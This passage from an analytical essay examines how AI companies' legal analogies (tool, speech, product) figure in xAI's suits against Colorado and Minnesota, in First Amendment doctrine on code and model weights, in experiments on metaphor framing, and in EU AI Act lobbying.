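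xAI's best reply is that Grok is one model. If the company retrains Grok to rank applicants differently, its answers about affirmative action may change too. Colorado's law partly anticipated this by exempting ordinary chatbots unless they played a substantial part in one of the listed decisions. To qualify, however, a chatbot needed a policy against "discriminatory or harmful" content, and "harmful" could cover a lot of lawful opinion. That condition gives xAI a better target than the duty of care does. A company can often meet the duty of care by giving a model separate instructions for hiring, or by testing it on sample résumés, without touching its political answers.

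The law also exempted the use of AI to widen an applicant pool in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Inserra regards this as punishing one viewpoint and permitting another. But advertising a job more widely isn't an opinion, and the exemption didn't depend on the views about diversity in a model's output. If the exemption was unfair, it was because it treated people unequally.

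Each resemblance protects developers from some rules and exposes them to others:

| What the state requires | Closest familiar case | Free speech objection |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot must give the state's view on a political question | Making a newspaper print a politician's reply | Strong |
| A chatbot must avoid lawful but "harmful" opinions | Censoring a newspaper's opinion page | Strong |
| A developer must take care that its model doesn't rank applicants by race | Stopping a newspaper from sorting jobs by sex | Weak |
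| A developer must list its sources of data | An ingredient list | Weak |
| A developer must publish how it manages the risk of discrimination | A platform's report on hate speech | Uncertain |

If courts accepted the newspaper comparison for everything a model does, civil rights law would largely not apply to automated hiring, but if they treated everything as conduct, a state could decide what Grok says about its governor. Courts have also been cautious about applying the comparison to software that personalises what people see. In August 2026 a federal judge declined to block a California law restricting personalised feeds because Google, Meta and TikTok hadn't shown that the law infringed their First Amendment rights, according to Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*.

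### The Justice Department and the replacement law

On 24 April 2026, fifteen days after xAI sued, the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. The Justice Department (2026) relied on the Equal Protection Clause, which limits unequal treatment by states. It objected that Colorado required companies to prevent unintended differences between racial groups or the sexes, but exempted discrimination meant to advance diversity. In its own complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department argued that businesses would have to adjust their systems by demographic group to avoid liability.

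The government's argument doesn't depend on Grok being speech, and would apply equally to a paper questionnaire. Its officials spoke of states making companies "infect their products" with ideology. The word "products" suits plaintiffs who sue over chatbots better than it suits xAI.

Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law rather than defend it in court. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement that also covers any replacement passed in the same session. The pause lasts until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI must file that request within 28 days of the state adopting its final rules.

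LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that Colorado repealed SB 24-205 on 14 May and replaced it with SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes the new law as narrower and more reliant on disclosure. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the attorney general would hold a hearing on the new rules on 26 October. By mid-November, xAI had not yet asked for its injunction.

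No court has therefore ruled on xAI's claim that designing a model is speech. The only ruling on a free speech claim in either suit is Bernal's, which is preliminary and concerns what xAI must disclose about Grok, not Grok's output. Because Colorado's new law relies more on disclosure, xAI may now have to depend more on the compelled speech argument that Bernal found unconvincing. A Ninth Circuit decision wouldn't bind a Colorado court, but the judge would probably read it.

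Federal pressure on the states continued. A federal proposal reported in July still singled out Colorado's law, although Colorado had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In August the Justice Department supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law that bars companies from letting users create realistic intimate images of identifiable people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

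A judge in Minnesota refused an injunction, mainly because xAI had waited almost until the law took effect and hadn't shown irreparable harm, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains. On 2 October an appeals court paused the law. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it offers no guidance on whether an image generator's output is speech.

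### From source code to model weights

Lawyers who argue that software is speech usually begin with *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the government told him he needed an arms export licence. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way of controlling a machine, which is close to calling it a tool.

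*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the full court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. But in 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate.

Model weights don't fit that reasoning well. A cryptographer could read Bernstein's program and learn his method, but a person who read a model's billions of weights would learn almost nothing. xAI's Colorado complaint describes weights as "a matrix of numerical values" that a model learns without human-defined rules. Nobody wrote those numbers to communicate anything. Researchers can work out what some parts of a model do, but they do it by experiment rather than by reading the weights.

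A defender of weights as speech can answer that nobody reads the holes in a player piano's paper roll, yet a state couldn't ban a roll because it disliked the tune. This example, which an earlier ruling in Bernstein's case used, shows that speech doesn't have to be readable by humans. But a piano roll holds a tune that someone composed, while weights can produce an enormous number of texts that nobody has written. Weights are most like the roll when a model has memorised an existing text.

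Publishing weights may still deserve some protection, because scientists share them so that others can check and build on their work. That protection would matter most against a law requiring a licence to publish weights, since courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people ask permission to speak. It wouldn't help xAI much in its present suits, because California's law requires a description of data and Colorado's dealt with a model's effects on applicants.

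First Amendment protection also wouldn't rule out regulation. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the law targeted what the program did. The same reasoning could support a rule about models that can break into computer networks by themselves. A rule about models that explain chemistry would be harder to defend, because the danger comes from the information in the model's answers.

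## Whether the comparisons changed the law

A judge who relies on a comparison usually says so in the opinion, as Judge Furman did when he quoted the paper that Google had paid for. Legislators don't have to give reasons. The EU followed the tool argument when it tied the high-risk label to uses. The argument may have persuaded people, or it may have only supplied the wording for a decision made because companies had unusually good access to officials or because governments wanted a European competitor to OpenAI.

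Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI describes cases where he thinks the choice of analogy materially influenced internet policy. Psychologists have tested the more modest claim that a metaphor can change which policy a reader prefers.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known test, which Maas cites, is an experiment on crime in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). They gave 485 Californian students a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. The crime figures were the same in both versions. Asked what the city should do, 74 percent of the "beast" group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56 percent of the "virus" group. The others suggested social reforms, such as better schools. Only 3 percent identified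 the metaphor as the part of the text that had influenced them most.

Changing one word in the opening sentence produced a similar gap in a second experiment, 71 percent against 54. But asking people for a synonym of "beast" or "virus" before they read a neutral report had no effect, so the word seemed to matter only when it described crime. In two further experiments, people chose which aspect of Addison's crime problem to investigate. The metaphor affected their choice when it came at the start of the report but not at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky took this to suggest that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret what they read next.

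If that is right, comparisons should have the most influence before lawmakers have a draft. Mensch made his comparison with C more than two and a half years after the Commission's first draft of the AI Act.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, found no such effect. They pointed out that the original study had no neutral version, so nobody could tell which metaphor had influenced people. They added one, "Crime is a problem", and ran four experiments, with 253 people in the Netherlands and then 259, 252 and 1,026 in the United States. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers scored each person from 0 to 2 by counting how many of their top two choices were enforcement rather than reform.

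In the largest experiment, which had enough participants to detect a small effect, the averages were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". The first two experiments also measured opinion before people read the text. In the American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15, by about the same amount whichever version people read. The news of rising crime had changed their opinions, and the researchers detected no additional effect from the metaphor.

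The two teams asked slightly different questions, since the students in 2011 had to think of a policy themselves, while Steen and colleagues supplied a list. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky also supplied a list in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) and still found an effect. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), they reported that opinion on crime had shifted but that the metaphors still influenced it.

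A meta-analysis, which pools many studies, gives a better estimate than either team's results. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, combined 91 studies of political metaphors with 34,783 participants. They left out the 2011 crime study because it had no neutral version. They measured each effect by Cohen's d:

d = (average with the metaphor − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

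The overall effect was 0.11 standard deviations (d = 0.11). The standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, about 54 percent of people who read a metaphor would lean further in its direction than the average person who didn't, compared with 50 percent if it had no effect. The estimate may be a little high, since journal studies tended to find larger effects than dissertations and conference papers did.

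Metaphorical words had almost no effect (d = 0.04), while describing an issue through the logic of something else had a larger one (d = 0.22). A news story can, for example, treat an election like a war by concentrating on the candidates' tactics, without using any military words. A categorical analogy is closer to this second kind of metaphor because it applies reasoning about one thing to another. So calling AI a "tool" in passing probably has very little effect, while a full comparison with electric motors, like Ng's, might have slightly more. Neither kind of metaphor significantly affected what people intended to do.

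Experiments may understate the effect of real political language. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017) reviewed 109 studies and found that the metaphors discourse analysts examine are typically more negative and extreme than those tested in experiments.

### Experiments on descriptions of AI

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. The 718 American participants read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems. One version said nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while another referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The wording made little or no difference to whom readers blamed for harm, whether they feared losing control of AI, or how much they trusted safety tests.

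Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The articles compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons, but they also gave many other reasons to worry, so the experiment can't show whether the comparison had any effect of its own.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) measured support for regulation, which Hou and colleagues did not ask about. Their experiment, with 2,142 Americans, presented AI's effects on the environment as either good or bad. The positive message lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. However, the messages differed in what they told people about AI, not in what they compared it to.

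The FrameWorks Institute, which advises campaigners on communication, has tested metaphors for AI. Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes survey experiments with 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. Some participants read that AI amplifies society's biases, or that it breaks data into shreds and tapes them back together, and then rated policies such as compulsory audits and a federal department of AI. Neither metaphor places AI in a legal class, so the surveys don't test the companies' comparisons.

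FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that people tend to see AI as an objective tool for making life easier, and therefore blame the user when something goes wrong and underestimate the need to regulate the industry. If many people already think this way, a lawmaker who agrees with the tool argument may have held that view before any company argued for it.

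None of these experiments called AI a tool for one group and a weapon for another and then asked both about regulation.

### What the public compares AI to

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete a sentence beginning "AI is like". They surveyed about 1,000 people in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024 and collected 11,790 valid answers. They used software to group answers with similar meanings, then merged the groups by hand into 20 common metaphors.

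People most often compared AI to a tool or a brain, with about 10 percent of answers each, followed by a search engine with 9 percent. Only 0.5 percent compared it to a thief. Over the period, the share of human-like comparisons rose by 34 percent. People became more likely to compare AI to a friend, teacher or assistant and less likely to compare it to a computer or search engine. A software measure of how warm the answers sounded rose by 41 percent, while a similar measure of competence fell by 8 percent.

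Programming languages, infrastructure, weapons and speech aren't among the 20 metaphors, partly because the researchers asked how AI works, not about its legal status. But their absence also suggests that companies didn't take most of their comparisons from popular opinion and hadn't made them popular by 2024.

People whose metaphors made AI sound warm and competent trusted it more and were more willing to use it. Cheng and colleagues don't claim that the metaphors caused this, since good experiences with a chatbot could produce both the metaphors and the trust. They also didn't ask about regulation.

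### From readers to legislators

A single metaphor should have less effect on a legislator than on a student reading one paragraph about an invented city. Members of the European Parliament heard rival arguments for almost three years, had staff and party colleagues to consult, and had to defend their votes.

An effect as small as the one Brugman and colleagues found could decide a close vote, but Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The earlier bargaining was much tighter, but it involved far fewer people, and an average over thousands of readers is a poor guide to what would persuade one minister.

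The experiments make it unlikely that the word "tool" by itself changed the Act. They don't test whether a detailed argument did, especially one that company staff could explain in person and defend when questioned.

### Who got the meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted the meetings EU lawmakers and officials held about AI. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 in 2023, up to mid-October, and two-thirds of them (185) were with companies and trade associations, up from 56 percent between 2019 and 2022. Civil society groups had about one meeting in ten. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes.

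For Parliament, the group used records that the website Parltrack had collected, and included meetings whose descriptions mentioned AI. The figures therefore miss meetings that members didn't register or described vaguely.

Meetings with officials don't prove influence, because companies that expect new duties have more reason than most people to ask for a meeting, and officials need technical information from those companies. Industry was also divided, since many small firms wanted model makers to have more duties.

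The timing doesn't fit a simple account of lobbying either. Parliament voted in June 2023 to give model makers duties under Article 28b, after 225 of the 277 meetings had taken place. The busiest month was March, with 67 meetings, when members were considering whether to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Parliament later dropped that idea, so the lobbying may have partly worked. But Voss's objection to the idea was a good one, and could have persuaded members without any lobbying.

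Little is known about what companies said in these meetings. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, told Corporate Europe Observatory that OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT and asked for "flexibility", and that Microsoft staff had argued for voluntary commitments. She didn't mention any comparison. Companies also gained information through their access. The paper in which Microsoft asked the EU to cover only the most capable models is dated 13 October 2023, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a separate tier for them.

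France provides better evidence that national interest mattered. Its Council draft of May 2022 would have put duties on the makers of some general-purpose systems, but by November 2023 France opposed binding rules for models. OpenAI and Google were already making the tool argument in 2022, so that argument alone can't explain the change.

France now had Mistral, which started in May 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks and had a former digital minister, Cédric O, as an adviser. Corporate Europe Observatory's source said Germany increasingly supported the French position. The German company Aleph Alpha had recently raised $500 million to develop language models, and economy minister Robert Habeck said Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe.

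This before-and-after comparison is imperfect because a government that chairs the Council has to find a text that others can accept, so the 2022 draft may not have been what France itself wanted. ChatGPT had also appeared in the meantime, but its success had led Parliament to propose more rules for models, so it doesn't easily explain why France wanted fewer.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

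Copied wording would help show where a clause came from. In 2013 the LobbyPlag project compared lobbyists' papers with proposed amendments to the EU's data protection law and found passages that members of the European Parliament had copied word for word. A researcher could test the AI Act in a similar way by taking unusual phrases that Meta suggested in its 134-page document and searching for them in earlier and later drafts of the Act.

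A phrase that first appeared in Meta's document and then in a draft law would be good evidence that Meta had supplied the wording, but not that a comparison had persuaded anyone. To show persuasion, a researcher would need to find the comparison in the officials' own reasoning, preferably in private notes, where they have less need to sound principled.

Lawmakers whose interests favored regulating models would also be a better test of whether the comparisons persuaded anyone. If a government with no AI industry heard Mensch compare models to the programming language C and then turned against rules for models, national interest would be a poor explanation. Someone who really thinks of models as tools should also want strict duties for the businesses that use them, even businesses in their own country.

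The final text of the Act is some evidence that arguments mattered. The companies lost on disclosing training material but did better on the high-risk label, where the tool argument is strongest. If access alone had decided the outcome, they should have done about equally well on both. But publishers and other copyright owners were lobbying for disclosure, so the companies may have lost on that issue because of this opposition rather than a better argument.

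Mensch's comparison of models to the C programming language probably did not change the law. France had an economic reason to oppose rules for models before he published it, and no official is known to have changed position because of it.

### Do companies change their comparisons?

A company that believes its own comparison should use it even when it is inconvenient. In 2023, companies seemed not to do this. In March, Microsoft asked the Commission to regulate applications rather than the technology, but in May it published a policy paper supporting licences for developers of the most capable models. That month, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

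| Company | One statement | Another statement | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2022: GPT-3 is not high-risk by itself | May 2023: superintelligence may need international inspectors | GPT-3 was far weaker than the systems the inspectors would check |
| Microsoft | March 2023: regulate applications, not the technology | May 2023: license developers of the most capable models | The licences would cover few models |
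| Google | May 2023: the head of its AI laboratory warns of extinction | September 2023: cover the most capable models only in high-risk uses | The warning was about future AI, and he didn't speak for the whole company |
| Mistral | November 2023: a model is like C | 2026: models can orchestrate cyberattacks | Models had become much more capable |
| xAI | August 2024: Musk supports SB 1047 | December 2025: California can't make xAI describe its training data | The two laws deal with different problems |

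The explanations for OpenAI and Mistral are convincing. The one for Microsoft is fairly good too, because by October 2023 the company was also telling EU governments to focus on the most capable models.

Google's two positions are harder to reconcile. Its September paper on the most capable models would have covered them only once somebody deployed them for a high-risk use, but anyone worried about extinction should want checks before then. The simplest explanation may be that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, didn't write Google's lobbying papers.

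Musk can support rules to prevent catastrophes and oppose a rule about training data without contradicting himself, but a win for xAI could also weaken SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risks.

Altman's statements about licences look more like a reversal. In May 2023 he told senators that a new agency should license the most capable models. Later that month he said OpenAI would leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. At the Senate hearing in May 2025, he said needing government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

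Models became more capable in those two years, so the danger that justified licences in 2023 had, if anything, grown. Altman may have come to doubt that officials could run a licensing system well, or to worry more about China. Those would be respectable reasons to change his position, but they are unrelated to what kind of thing a model is.

### Warnings that opponents can use

Executives' warnings can help people who want much stricter rules than the executives do. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that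 AI could threaten humanity.

The warnings help the nonprofits because a company can't easily call a danger unforeseeable after its chief executive has described it in public. They are weaker evidence that the danger exists, since a forecast about future systems doesn't prove anything about the models a company is training now. The companies can also say they spoke out to get governments to act. If a court used their openness against them, other companies would have a reason to keep quiet.

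Critics of regulation see the same warnings as a way to promote rules that suit the companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks was responding to Amodei's plan, published in November, for outside testing and government power to block risky training. In 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory made a related complaint from the opposite political direction, arguing that talk of existential risk gave companies access to politicians and distracted from harms that AI was already causing.

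The nonprofits need a court to take the executives' warnings seriously. Sacks's accusation is most damaging if the executives don't mean those warnings, but even a sincere warning can lead to rules that favour the company giving it.
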